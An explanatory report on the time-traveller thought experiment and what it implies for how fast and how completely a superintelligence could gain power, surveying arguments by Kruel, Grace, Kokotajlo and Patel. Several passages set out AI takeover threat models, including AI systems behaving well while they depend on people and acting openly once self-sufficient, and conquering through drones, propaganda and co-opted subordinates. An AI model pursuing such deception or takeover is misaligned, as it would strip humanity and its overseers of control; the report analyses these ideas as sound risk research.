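# Could modern people sent back in time conquer a pre-industrial society? The thought experiment and what it says about an intelligence explosion

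## The question and the versions in which it has been asked

The time-travel thought experiment asks what a small number of modern people could achieve if they arrived in a pre-industrial society, such as ancient Rome or medieval Europe, with modern knowledge and little else. They might try to defeat its army, rule it, or give it an Industrial Revolution centuries early. Novelists have used the idea since the nineteenth century. Since about 2012, people who argue over the future of artificial intelligence have used it too, because it seems to bear on how much power a lead in intelligence would give a machine, and how fast, which they cannot test directly.

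An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress keeps speeding up. In the simplest account, an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to help build its successor, which does the same research better or faster, so the next round takes less time. Such a process might produce superintelligence, an AI system better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. Neither definition requires factories, armies or money, so an AI system could in principle be superintelligent while controlling only the computers it ran on. People disagree sharply about what it could do from there.

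*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists possible gains that include medical advances that greatly extend healthy life and enough wealth for everyone to live in a way that present-day billionaires would envy. The dangers it lists include AI takeover, in which an AI system with aims its makers did not intend overpowers humanity, and takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence. Both the gains and the dangers depend on turning thought into physical results. Somebody has to make and test the medicine, and a would-be ruler needs some hold over the people who have the weapons. The Roman thought experiment concerns only the means of taking over and assumes the motive, so it cannot show whether an AI system would want to do so.

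The thought experiment uses time travellers as a stand-in for a superintelligence, which nobody has met. A modern engineer has much the same brain as a Roman one, so they differ in what they know, which is easy to picture. This report calls the people sent back the travellers and the people they arrive among the hosts. The travellers have hindsight: they know which inventions work and roughly in what order they came. They mostly lack know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. They also leave behind the production chain, meaning the tools, materials and suppliers needed to make a thing, and those needed to make them in turn. History also provides a baseline, because we know roughly how long Europe took to get from Rome to the steam engine without travellers. We have no comparable estimate for getting from today's technology to whatever a superintelligence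 would build.

### Forerunners outside the AI debate

In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), Hank Morgan, a foreman at a Hartford arms factory, wakes up in sixth-century England. He escapes execution by predicting a solar eclipse, becomes the king's chief minister, and spends years quietly building schools, factories and a telegraph network. The Church then turns the country against him. In the last battle he and some fifty boys kill about 25,000 knights with electric fences and Gatling guns, but are then trapped behind the bodies. Morgan has unusually broad practical skills for a time traveller. He could make guns, engines and boilers before he left, and he came from an age when one mechanic could still master much of the machinery around him.

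In L. Sprague de Camp's *Lest Darkness Fall* (1939), an archaeologist named Martin Padway lands in Rome in AD 535, when the Goths ruled Italy. He has no weapons and starts by distilling brandy on borrowed money. He then builds a printing press and a semaphore telegraph, but his gunpowder and clocks fail. By the end he is steering the Gothic kingdom's politics and wars, hoping to prevent the Dark Ages.

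In 2011 a Reddit user asked whether a modern unit of US Marines could destroy the Roman Empire under Augustus. James Erwin, a writer, answered with instalments of a story, "Rome, Sweet Rome", in which a Marine expeditionary unit vanishes from Afghanistan and reappears near Rome. Such a unit has roughly 2,200 people, with vehicles and aircraft. Unlike Padway, who has no supplies to run out of, the Marines begin with overwhelming force that depends on a fixed stock of fuel and ammunition.

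*Civilization from scratch*, a 2019 blog post that is explicitly not about AI, asks the milder question of how far one person could advance an earlier civilisation with only the knowledge in their head. The post opens with an obstacle that the novels skip. A traveller who moved in time but not in place would usually land far from any settlement, and would have to survive for a while before teaching anyone anything.

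### Versions aimed at AI

Alexander Kruel turned the Roman question into an argument about AI in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which he posted under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning and AI risk. The post dates from 2012 at the earliest, since it cites a blog entry from February of that year. Kruel argued against donating to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that worked on preventing an AI catastrophe. He broke the case for the charity into a chain of premises and attacked them one at a time. He used the Roman question against the premise that running a simple algorithm fast enough would be enough to outsmart and overpower humanity.

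He asked whether a group of 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists could "easily wipe away the Roman empire". He thought they could not, because even if each had a machine gun, they would run out of ammunition, the Romans would adapt, and nobody in the group could make more guns.

Kruel also posed the reverse case. Would a Babylonian mathematician discover modern science if he were uploaded into a supercomputer and could think at enormous speed? If the whole Babylonian world ran faster, its people would reach some insights sooner, but how much sooner if many of them depend on experiments that can't be sped up? The Babylonian thinks fast but lacks the hindsight of the hundred experts in Rome, who think at ordinary speed. Kruel presented both cases on the same page, but people who use time travel to discuss AI tend to switch between them without distinguishing them.

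Katja Grace, a researcher best known for her surveys of AI experts, took up the subject in 2020 after people she knew had privately discussed the claim that some humans would have a chance of taking over the world if they went back in time. She found the claim implausible, and began with a more modest question, whether a person who went back about a thousand years could gain more social power there than they have now. She considered different travellers to AD 1200. An ordinary person, she argued, cannot reliably draw a bicycle, let alone build one, while a bicycle expert might manage a poor one with help from local smiths and carpenters. (A reader pointed out that Twain had already put bicycles into Camelot.) Finally, she imagined the whole of 2020 society arriving in 1200, including metalworkers and factory builders. She doubted that even this society could immediately return to its old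 level, because people who can make modern things from modern things may not know how to make them from medieval ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed with her about conquest. He thought that a well-prepared traveller with the right skills could take over the world, because a slight lead over the local technology would be enough to win one region, and that region's army could then conquer the others. He also estimated how long this would take, which is rare in this literature. Someone who arrived in 1700 might need twenty years or less, and someone who arrived in the Stone Age could perhaps succeed in two hundred.

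The subject came up again for Kokotajlo in 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and the blogger Scott Alexander on the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. They discussed AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Alexander's month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion. Patel doubted that superintelligence could transform science and industry as quickly as the scenario describes, and he gave two historical thought experiments. First he imagined a million superintelligences in the 1960s with orders to cure cancer. If the cure depends on simulating a whole cell on a computer, they would first have to invent and mass-produce modern chips, which in reality took some forty years of building successive generations of chip factories. Then he imagined the emperor Constantine deciding that Rome should have an Industrial Revolution and somehow realizing that this required machines, and asked what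 Constantine would do next.

Kokotajlo liked the analogy but replaced the emperor with a group of present-day people who understand industrialisation in outline but have no hands-on ability to build the machines. Without visitors, he said, the Industrial Revolution took 2,000 years to arrive. If the travellers could bring it about in 200 years, that would be a tenfold speed-up, and if they could do it in 20, a hundredfold one. He did not claim to know which was closer. The 2,000 years is a round number, and the size of the speed-up depends on which emperor is chosen. From Constantine's death in 337 to about 1760, a common date for the start of industrialisation in Britain, is a little over 1,400 years, which would make the speed-ups about sevenfold and seventyfold.

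"The Renaissance Foom", an essay from 2026, uses history to illustrate pace rather than conquest or construction. Its title comes from "foom", a slang word for an intelligence explosion. Its author credits the idea to a comment by Kokotajlo and compresses the period from 1340 to 2020 into five imaginary years, so that each stands for about 136 real ones. Watt improves the steam engine in February of the fourth year, and the telephone arrives that December. In the fifth year the Wright brothers fly in February and astronauts walk on the Moon in July. There are no time travellers. The reader takes the part of someone in the host society, a scholar who lives through all 680 years but experiences them as five. The author calls the essay an intuition pump and takes no position on the mechanics of an intelligence explosion, so it can convey what such a rate of change would be like to live through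 but gives no reason to expect it.

Other writers use real conquests instead of time travel. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws on encounters between unequal societies, including Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztec Empire with a small force and many local allies, and the British colonisation of Australia. It compares the Australian case to a superintelligence that gradually takes control of key resources and institutions, without a decisive battle, until human interests no longer count politically. The Roman versions leave out this possibility, since the travellers in them either win or lose a contest.

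### What each version fixes

Although these writers appear to be arguing about one question, their versions differ on nearly every setting that could affect the answer.

| Version | Travellers | Equipment | Preparation | Era | Goal | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome, Sweet Rome" | About 2,200 Marines | Vehicles, aircraft, weapons | None | Rome under Augustus | Destroy the empire | Open |
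| Kruel | 100 scientists and strategists | At most a machine gun each | None stated | Roman Empire | "Wipe away" the empire | Open |
| *Civilization from scratch* | One | None, not even notes | None | Any | Advance the civilisation | Open |
| Grace, opening case | One ordinary person | None | None | AD 1200 | More social power than at home | Open |
| Grace, final case | Everyone alive in 2020 | None | None | AD 1200 | Return to 2020 technology | Open |
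| Kokotajlo's reply to Grace | One person with the right skills | Little or none | Thorough | Stone Age to 1700 | Rule the world | 20 to 200 years |
| Patel, cancer case | A million superintelligences | 1960s industry | None stated | 1960s | Cure cancer | Open |
| Patel and Kokotajlo, Rome | A group of present-day people | None | High-level picture only | Roman Empire | Industrialise | 200 or 20 years |

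The last column has the least in it, because only Kokotajlo gives a number for the time allowed. Yet time is nearly the whole question for anyone interested in an intelligence explosion. Industrialising Rome in 150 years would be astonishing, but it would still be poor support for a scenario in which AI systems remake the economy within a year or two.

Preparation also matters more than its column suggests. A traveller to China around 400 BC who had first learned the language of the time, and who carried designs for gunpowder weapons and repeating crossbows, would face a different task from someone sent back without warning, and language alone could determine how the first month went.

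The table has no column for the travellers' relationship with their hosts, because most versions don't state it. Constantine already rules Rome, so he can order mines dug and workshops built without conquering anyone. Kokotajlo's question about 200 or 20 years concerns building, and leaves aside how his travellers would get the authority to build. Grace's bicycle expert depends on craftsmen who are willing to help. Kruel's hundred face an empire that is trying to kill them. An argument about how fast a cooperative Rome could industrialise is therefore little evidence about whether a hostile Rome would fall, and vice versa.

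In Kruel's version, where a hundred travellers with machine guns face the Roman Empire, the answer depends heavily on their goal. In the discussion under his post, Kruel said he had never denied that such a group might kill the consul and wipe out the Senate. He denied that this would amount to conquest, just as an AI system that wiped out Washington would not thereby rule the world. Rough arithmetic supports this distinction. If each traveller brought 1,000 rounds, the group would have 100,000. The Senate under Augustus had about 600 members, and his army had perhaps 250,000 to 300,000 men, so the travellers would have more than 150 rounds per senator but less than half a round per soldier. This does not prove that Rome would have won, because real armies give up long before the last man falls. But the two goals differ enough that people could give opposite answers about the same hundred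 travellers without contradicting each other, provided they had different goals in mind. Kruel's phrase "wipe away" could describe either goal, and some of the quarrel under his post was about what he had meant by it.

### How the elements map onto AI

Broadly, the travellers stand for AI systems, their hosts for humanity, and hindsight for greater intelligence. Kruel spelled out the analogy most explicitly. His group of experts stands for an AI system's initial resources, their knowledge for whatever the system could come up with by thinking, given those resources, and the Roman Empire for present-day society. The machine guns stand for the supercomputer on which the system runs, and the travellers' discovery that they cannot make more guns corresponds to an AI system being unable to get more computing power simply by being clever. Kruel gave the billion-dollar plants that make mobile phone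 chips as an example of what such a system would need but lack.

The other settings have counterparts too. The number of travellers corresponds to the number of copies of an AI system that can run at once, and their preparation corresponds to the system's training. The era sets the size of the lead. A visitor to 1700 is a few centuries ahead of the hosts, and a visitor to the Stone Age is many thousands of years ahead. The time allowed corresponds to the months or years before humans notice what is happening and respond. In the industrial versions, it corresponds to the interval between the first superintelligence and an economy that robots can run.

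The hosts represent humanity in every version, but their role depends on what the travellers want. They are opponents if the goal is conquest, but if the goal is industry, the travellers need them alive and willing to be workers, suppliers and customers. AI 2027 contains the same division. Kokotajlo explained to Patel that AI systems with their own aims would have reason to behave while they needed people to maintain their computers, and could act more openly once automated factories had made them self-sufficient.

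Hindsight has the least obvious counterpart, because it is knowledge and intelligence is an ability. A traveller knows that steam can drive a machine because other people discovered it. A superintelligence would have to work out for itself which technologies that nobody has yet invented are possible. Patel separated the two by asking whether people who remember roughly how the next 2,000 years went would be more useful in the Roman economy than a superintelligence that knows nothing about that period. He preferred the people. Kokotajlo guessed that the superintelligence would do better, partly because it could reason its way to the idea of a steam engine and partly because it would learn more from each attempt to build one.

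## The case that a small lead is enough to conquer

Kokotajlo has made the most detailed case that travellers with a modest lead could conquer their hosts. He was answering an argument he had heard from several people, including Grace and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control. In his paraphrase, they argued that one party can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. It must either start out very powerful, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An intelligence explosion inside a single company could produce such growth, but they thought AI progress would probably spread across many companies and countries, so nobody would get far enough ahead.

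Kokotajlo (2020) thought history contradicted the premise about combined power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, he argued that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world while holding a minuscule fraction of its resources. His examples were Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He thought these men had better technology and more diplomatic and strategic cunning than their opponents, but not by much. He warned that he was not a historian. When readers objected that epidemics explained much of the conquerors' success in the Americas, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories.

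He applied the same reasoning to time travel in comments on Grace's post *cultural accumulation*. He admitted that his travellers' task is harder because they start with less than Cortés did.

### Beating one neighbour at a time

One commenter under Grace's post guessed that a medieval society would need three to ten generations to reach modern technology, even if everyone had a modern education and nobody fought any wars. Kokotajlo agreed but said that this did not matter, because the travellers would only need better weapons than their medieval enemies to conquer them.

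One bullet design shows how small such a step could be. Gunsmiths in 1700 already made rifled barrels, which are far more accurate than smooth ones, but most armies avoided them because soldiers had to force a tight-fitting ball down the barrel. In the 1840s the French officer Claude-Étienne Minié introduced a bullet with a hollow base, which slides in easily and expands when the gun fires. A traveller who remembered the design would need lead, a mould and patient gunsmiths, all available in 1700.

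Kokotajlo argued that the travellers' new technology need not spread through the regions they control, or even through their whole army, as long as their most elite troops have it. They would then have much less to manufacture, since a workshop too small to supply a nation might still supply 2,000 elite soldiers.

He also thought hindsight would make those first weapons much easier to produce. He said that someone who knows a thing is possible is 90% of the way to making it, and that someone who also remembers what it looked like and roughly how it worked is 99% of the way. He can't have meant these figures as measurements, and the last 1% could still take a long time. De Camp's Padway knows that gunpowder is possible and roughly how it works, but he still fails to make it.

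Once the travellers control one region, its army helps them take the next. Kokotajlo's answer to the claim about combined power depends on this step. Suppose a continent has ten kingdoms, each with a strength of 1, and the travellers take control of one and raise its strength to 1.5 with better weapons. After each victory they recruit half of the beaten army and equip it to the same standard, and their own losses are too small to matter. They would lose a war against the other nine kingdoms together, but they need to beat only one at a time. The first victory raises their strength to 2.25. After the fifth it is 5.25, which for the first time exceeds the combined strength of the remaining kingdoms, now 4. The travellers therefore gain more power than everyone else combined by conquering, and don't need it to begin.

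The argument is vulnerable to alliances. In the example, two neighbours who joined forces at the outset would have had a combined strength of 2, enough to beat the travellers' 1.5. Kokotajlo has pointed out that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could always gang up on the strongest and usually don't. He also describes military takeover as largely a matter of persuading people to obey, which a conqueror does by looking like the best side to back and by beating rivals. On this view, a neighbour who sees the travellers win may join them instead of allying against them. Both responses have been common in history. Europe around 1700 is a difficult setting for the theory, though, because its rulers were practised at forming alliances against a stronger power. In 1701 England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs formed one against Louis XIV of France, who had the strongest army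 in Europe.

Whether neighbours join or resist depends partly on the travellers' political skill, which Kokotajlo made a condition of success. He reached this view by imagining that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left. Kokotajlo doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He inferred that equipment could not fully explain the conquests. He guessed that the other factor was cunning, which the Spaniards and Portuguese had more of because they had invaded unfamiliar societies before, while their opponents had never been invaded in this way.

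This explanation counts against modern travellers, who have almost no experience of conquest. They could learn from past conquests, as Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés's, and they would have many more examples. But judging which promises an ally will let you break is a practical skill, and someone who has only read history may have very little of it. Kokotajlo accepted that most people would fail. He thought the plot of Twain's novel was plausible only if the Connecticut Yankee was the right sort of person and had prepared well beforehand. He therefore claims only that some possible traveller could conquer the world.

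Kokotajlo similarly concluded that better software for drones, missile defence, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough for an AI system to take over the world. It might not need any new physical technology, and would not need fantastic inventions such as swarms of self-replicating machines. It would have to be about as cunning and experienced, relative to its opponents, as the conquistadors were, though it would not need to be able to talk anyone into anything. He noted that no AI system will have experience of taking over the world, but suggested that greater intelligence might make up for this. The conquistadors provide no evidence for that suggestion, since he attributed their advantage to experience.

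### Counting the doublings

We can judge Kokotajlo's figures of 20 years from 1700 and 200 years from the Stone Age by counting how many times the travellers would have to double the number of people they control. Estimates of the world's population in 1700 mostly fall between 600 and 680 million. Going from 500 people to 600 million means multiplying by 1.2 million, or about 20 doublings. Using 680 million instead would add less than a fifth of a doubling.

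| Starting point | People to be ruled | Doublings | Pace over 20 years | Pace over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 travellers, 1700 | 600 million | 20 | One a year | One a decade |
| One traveller, 1700 | 600 million | 29 | One every 8 months | One every 7 years |
| One traveller, end of the last ice age | About 5 million | 22 | One every 11 months | One every 9 years |
| A traveller who already controls France, 1700 | 600 million | 5 | One every 4 years | One every 40 years |

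Kokotajlo made a similar count in orders of magnitude, or multiplications by ten. He said that a lone traveller needs about eight of them, and that someone who starts with a few hundred men already has two, a quarter of the total. More exactly, going from one person to 600 million takes 8.8 orders of magnitude, and starting with 500 people provides 2.7 of them, a little under a third. The rounding doesn't affect his argument. A more important issue is that both methods treat every multiplication as equally hard.

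Another commenter under *cultural accumulation* denied this, claiming that the gap between being alone and having two dozen companions is larger than the gap between two dozen and a million. In doublings, that makes the first four or five harder than the next fifteen. The commenter complained that the discussion had skipped the main difficulties, such as surviving the first three days, and said that the other serious ones were all about people: whom to approach, how to talk to them, and who already has power and why. The commenter's plan was to learn the local language beforehand, bring plastic jewels to trade, find a friend with a spare room outside a large town, and then win followers by teaching hygiene as a sacred ritual while diseases the traveller had brought killed everyone else. The plan doesn't involve advanced weapons because it is meant to get the traveller through the early doublings,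 when there is nobody else to carry them.

The late doublings would also be difficult. If the number of people under their rule doubled every year, the 500 travellers would rule about 512,000 people after ten years, slightly fewer than lived in London in 1700, and about 65 million after seventeen. They would then have three years to subdue almost nine-tenths of humanity, including Qing China and Mughal India, each with well over 100 million people. A ship took roughly six months to sail from Europe to India, so sending a message and getting a reply could take a year.

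A conqueror on a 20-year deadline would therefore have to move much faster than one doubling a year at first, to leave time to cross the oceans. This seems possible, because Cortés went from about 500 men to an empire of several million people in a little over two years. That is roughly thirteen doublings, if everyone in the empire counts as under his control. He could do it because the Aztecs had already organised those millions, and anyone who takes control of an existing state gains many doublings at once. A traveller who became the real power behind Louis XIV would control some 20 million people and need only five more doublings.

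Yet Louis ruled those 20 million people for decades and did not manage even one more doubling. On most estimates, no state has ever ruled much more than a third of humanity, so every conqueror has stopped at least a doubling and a half short of the whole. When a reader asked Kokotajlo why conquest had never snowballed into a world empire, he compared it to wealth. Having money makes it easier to get more, but nobody has ever had all of it. He added that empires become harder to run as they grow, because messages have to travel further, more languages get in the way, and people lose the sense of a common enemy. These are good reasons to expect the last doublings to be slower than the middle ones, and he does not appear to have allowed for them in his 20-year figure.

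Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. He also argued that a power thirty years ahead of all the others could have taken over the world. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. Germany had about 80 million people in 1939, a population that would have had to double between four and five times to match the world's in 1910.

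A reader objected that the thirty years applied only to countries that were already a sizeable part of the world. For something that starts small, most of the puzzle is how it gets through the earlier doublings. Kokotajlo conceded that the necessary lead would depend on size and tried a smaller country. If the Estonia of 2020 arrived in 1920, he thought, it could probably take over the world, but he was less sure about an arrival in 1970. Estonia has about 1.3 million people, between ten and eleven doublings short of the world of 1920. His guesses therefore imply that about thirty years' lead makes up for four or five doublings, and about a century's for ten. (He later said that the 2019 essay contained a big mistake, though someone who reviewed it thought that the central claim survived.)

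A lone traveller to 1700 is more than 300 years ahead and 29 doublings short, which is roughly in line with those guesses. But the imaginary Germany and Estonia arrive with their armies, factories and power stations, while the traveller has only what they can remember and get local craftsmen to make. If that amounts to a better bullet and good advice about fortifications, the usable lead might be a few decades.

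### Which era would be easiest

Kokotajlo held that the task gets harder the further back the travellers go, because the hosts' ships and roads would limit how much of the world the travellers could reach in time. In 1700 European ships already sailed regularly to every inhabited continent except Australia, while most people in the Stone Age could go only as far as they could walk or paddle. Having more technology to rebuild would not make the task harder, since the travellers only ever need to surpass the local level.

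Another commenter in the same thread thought the reverse, provided that the hosts could already work metal, because the traveller's lead in skill and knowledge is smaller in later periods. If you went back to 1700, the commenter wrote, Louis XIV or someone like him would probably hear about you and find a way to copy some of your inventions. The hollow-based bullet would be easy to copy, because anyone who picked one up on a battlefield could see how it differed from a ball.

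The same commenter wanted a stable society with a strong ruler to befriend, partly to avoid being killed soon after arriving. The country should also have iron, coal, good farmland and access to the ocean. The commenter first chose Charlemagne, whose lands had all four and were at the western end of Europe, a convenient starting point for reaching America. The traveller would only have to persuade him not to divide the empire among his sons. The commenter then dropped Charlemagne in favour of fourteenth-century Venice or seventeenth-century Japan. Japan is a surprising choice from someone who had just warned against 1700, but its government restricted foreign contact so tightly from the 1630s that inventions made there might have spread abroad slowly.

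The two of them were thinking about different parts of the conquest. Copying threatens the travellers from the beginning, while they are trying to defeat their first few neighbours with a lead that may be worth only one and a half armies. Distance becomes the main obstacle near the end, when they have a large army but need to get it across an ocean. Starting earlier reduces the threat of copying but makes distance a bigger problem. The best date for a would-be world conqueror would be one when ocean-going ships existed but few rivals could copy a new weapon quickly. It is not obvious that such a date ever existed, since the states with the best ships also had good gunsmiths.

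Copying would hurt the travellers less than it hurts an ordinary inventor, who must think of something else once rivals have copied the bullet, because the travellers already know what came next. They could keep their lead by introducing a new improvement each time the enemy caught up with the last. But each improvement would probably be harder to make than the one before, and their early successes would give their rivals a strong reason to watch them closely.

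Kokotajlo's argument faces a different problem in the Stone Age. His method depends on taking over a region and using its army, but most people then lived in small bands without armies, so the travellers would have to create states before they could capture any. Conquest would take fewer doublings than in 1700, because the world held fewer people, and he allows ten times as long. But his suggestion that 200 years might be enough was tentative, and it is the less well supported of his two estimates.

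### Keeping control of distant subordinates

Since 500 travellers cannot govern 600 million people themselves, they would have to rely on hosts to command the armies and run the conquered regions. When a commenter asked what communication technology this would require, Kokotajlo guessed that communication would not be the limiting factor, because European empires had held colonies around the globe with messages that moved no faster than a sailing ship. He thought writing was probably essential and that clay tablets would not be enough, so the travellers would need paper and perhaps a printing press. In the Stone Age, they would have to introduce all of these themselves.

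Another participant replied that slow letters had worked for European empires because the people at each end had so much in common. A king who sent a governor to India knew how the man had grown up and could predict roughly what he would do. The travellers would have no such people to send. Suppose they write to a local commander telling him to improve morale. Months later they learn that he has put heads on poles at the city gate. They object, and after another half-year he replies, puzzled, that the situation obviously required it. Other subordinates might start wars with each other or sell the new weapons to the enemy. The travellers could found schools to train more reliable officials, but the teachers would alter or ignore whatever made no sense to them. The participant allowed that Rome had left much of its government to local people, so travellers who wanted only taxes and soldiers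 might get by with less control.

Some of these failures would damage Kokotajlo's argument more than others. A conqueror can survive badly governed provinces for a long time, as Spain did in the Americas. Rebellion does more damage, because it undoes earlier growth. Suppose that in each round the travellers double the number of people they rule and then lose a fifth of them to revolt. They now grow by 60% a round instead of 100%, and need about 30 rounds instead of 20 to reach 600 million. If they lost half each time, they would never grow. A commander who sold the new weapons might do the most harm, since the plan depends on the travellers' troops having weapons that their enemies lack. Giving those weapons only to elite troops would reduce the risk, but troops with the best weapons in the country would be well placed to overthrow the travellers.

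Kokotajlo agreed that the difficulties were real but did not think they undermined his position. He said that colonial kings quite frequently had the same trouble with their governors, and it was "still game over" for the conquered peoples. He expected an AI system that was taking over to have similar problems. Its human subordinates and the less capable AI systems working for it would constantly misunderstand its intentions and sometimes rebel, but he thought it would sort this out over time.

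The other participant then asked what Kokotajlo meant by "lost" and "game over", and whether he had in mind what happened to peoples under Rome or European colonialism, or something worse. The participant agreed that colonialism had lasting effects, but said "game over" seemed the wrong description of formerly colonised countries today. The participant also asked why historical conquests should count as evidence if Kokotajlo meant a defeat more complete than any in history.

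Kokotajlo answered that he meant a large relative loss of influence. If some event makes people ten times less likely to achieve a given improvement in the world, they should plan as though that event were the deadline, even if they keep some influence afterwards. This definition applies whether the AI systems that took the influence keep firm control or later lose it to other AI systems. He also said the historical cases resembled an AI takeover only in the ways that mattered for his argument. He thought there was mostly no precedent for how badly things might go afterwards, because the Aztecs' conquerors were at least human, and he expected the values of AI systems to differ from ours more than Spanish values differed from Aztec ones.

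His definition suits someone worried about AI, since people who have lost control of their future may not care much whether anybody else has gained it. But it changes the claim about the travellers. He first said that the right person could take over the world, and the problem of disloyal subordinates counts against that. His reply defends a different claim, that the hosts would lose. Suppose travellers armed a Roman faction with muskets, the faction's generals turned on the travellers, and the empire broke up into warring states that all had muskets. The Senate would have lost nearly all its influence, which meets Kokotajlo's test for defeat, even though the travellers might be dead.

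## The case that knowledge achieves little without tools and suppliers

Kokotajlo's travellers conquer with a few better weapons, which assumes they can get those weapons made. Grace's post, to which he was replying, gives reasons to doubt that travellers could make much at all. She was more interested in how a society stores what it knows than in conquest, so she imagined a series of travellers to AD 1200, each better informed than the last.

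### From one traveller to a whole society

The average person of 2020 understands few of the many machines they have used. Grace guessed that such a person could rebuild technology only to somewhere below the level of the nutcracker, which people in 1200 probably already had.

Someone who builds bicycles at home would do better. They know how the parts fit together but have always bought them, and don't know how to make the machines that make them. With help from local craftsmen, they could demonstrate the idea of a bicycle in wood, cast iron and leather, but Grace was unsure whether anyone would pay for the result or manage to ride it. One reader pointed out that a good bicycle depends on ball bearings, which are hidden inside the hubs, so a traveller who knew exactly what a bicycle looks like could still leave them out.

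Another reader asked what counts as a bicycle. The draisine of 1817 had two wooden wheels, a seat and a steering bar, and riders pushed it along with their feet. A medieval wheelwright could probably have built one. The Rover safety bicycle of 1885, which looks much like a modern one, needed steel tubes, a precisely made chain and ball bearings. The same reader wondered who would buy a bicycle in 1200, since anyone rich enough to pay for that much worked metal could afford a horse.

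Grace chose bicycles because they are unusually simple. She doubted that a microwave oven designer could introduce microwave ovens in 1200, or that a chip engineer could make much progress on chips, because both depend on too many layers of earlier technology. A chip starts as silicon with about one part per billion of impurities. A furnace grows the silicon into a single crystal, a saw slices it, and a projector prints patterns on the slices with light. The lenses, vacuum pumps and chemicals for these steps each come from a separate industry. A chip engineer may spend a career on one step and rely on suppliers for the rest.

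Grace then removed the problem of specialisation by imagining that all of 2020 society was sent back. She assumed that people would cooperate as well as they do now, rather than devote all their effort to avoiding persecution. She asked whether their combined knowledge would include how to rebuild the world of 2020.

Grace's doubt came from thinking about what each generation passes on. People in 1200 knew how to make their tools using the tools they had. Over the next twenty years or so, they worked out how to make slightly better ones and taught their children to make and use those. The children had little reason to learn the older methods or keep the older tools. If every generation does this, the people of 2020 inherit excellent tools and instructions for using them, but perhaps no record of how people got from medieval tools to modern ones. On this account, humanity keeps the best instructions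 for its current situation and discards many of the others, and much of its progress exists only in the tools themselves. Grace offered this as a possibility and asked her readers whether it was true.

One of them gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often write a language's compiler in the language itself, so they need the previous version to build the new one. Someone who had the complete code for such a compiler, but no working compiler of any kind, would have no easy way to run it.

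Another reader described a similar problem with steel. Bessemer converters, the large vessels that made steel cheap from the 1850s, take tons of metal to build, and people without a converter must produce that metal by slower and much more expensive methods. They also need machines to shape the parts, and those machines must be made of good metal too. Each new machine takes more work to build when there are fewer machines to help make it, so growth starts slowly even for people who know every step. A society where most people farm to feed themselves also has little food or labour to spare for building furnaces.

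As a rough illustration, the period from 1200 to 2020 can be divided into 41 steps of twenty years each. If present-day society had kept 95% of the methods, it would be missing about two of the 41 steps. If nobody could reinvent them, society could not return to 2020 technology. But if thousands of engineers who knew what they were looking for could fill each gap in five years, the two gaps would add only ten years. In both cases, Grace's doubt that everyone could immediately return to 2020 technology is reasonable, but her argument does not show that the delay would be long.

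Some of the old steps also survive. A reader noted that 2020 society includes historians and archaeologists who study old tools, and that people still know how to smelt bronze. Machinists know how to make a flat surface without having one to copy. They scrape three rough metal plates against one another in pairs until every pair matches. Two matching plates might both be curved, with a bulge in one fitting a hollow in the other, but all three pairs can match only if the plates are flat. Nineteenth-century engineers used this method to make the reference surfaces for their machine tools, and it would work equally well in 1200.

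Damascus steel, which Kokotajlo mentioned as lost knowledge, is a more awkward example. A reader replied that metallurgists now have a good idea of how smiths made it. The smiths used an Indian steel called wootz, which owed its special properties to traces of other metals in the ore. On the leading explanation, the mines with the right ore ran out, the smiths' methods stopped working, and the smiths gave up because they did not know that the ore mattered. The know-how disappeared along with a supplier, much as Grace would expect. Researchers later recovered it, but they used modern laboratories, which travellers would lack.

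Readers pointed out that even if everyone in 2020 were sent back, they would be extremely poor without their possessions, and many experts would have to work in farming and construction. One reader expected everybody to die of starvation and disease before getting very far. The world had roughly 400 million people in 1200 and 7.8 billion in 2020, so about twenty newcomers would arrive for every person medieval farms already fed. Readers who set this problem aside guessed that rebuilding the mines, factories and other infrastructure would take several decades, or one to three generations.

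### How well people know a bicycle

*Civilization from scratch* describes a natural first reaction to the thought experiment, which is that we could surely recover almost everything because we live surrounded by modern technology and already know many of the answers. One of Grace's readers was sure they could reach nineteenth-century technology, apart from chemistry, then conceded that this was a huge exception because chemistry includes metallurgy.

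Psychologists call this sort of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave it that name in 2002, when they found that people overrate their ability to explain how things work. Their evidence came from people's ratings of their own knowledge. Rebecca Lawson tested the knowledge itself in *The Science of Cycology*. She gave people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She then asked them to pick the correct version of each from four pictures, so that she could tell ignorance from bad drawing. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle, such as a frame that joins the two wheels and makes steering impossible.

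| Group | People | At least one error when drawing | At least one error when choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts who could see a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |

Almost all the non-experts had learned to ride, and nearly half owned a bicycle. Their most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, which would require it to stretch whenever the rider steered. Telling people to think about how a bicycle works did not help. The group given that instruction made more errors, which Lawson attributed largely to its including more women, who made more of these mistakes than men.

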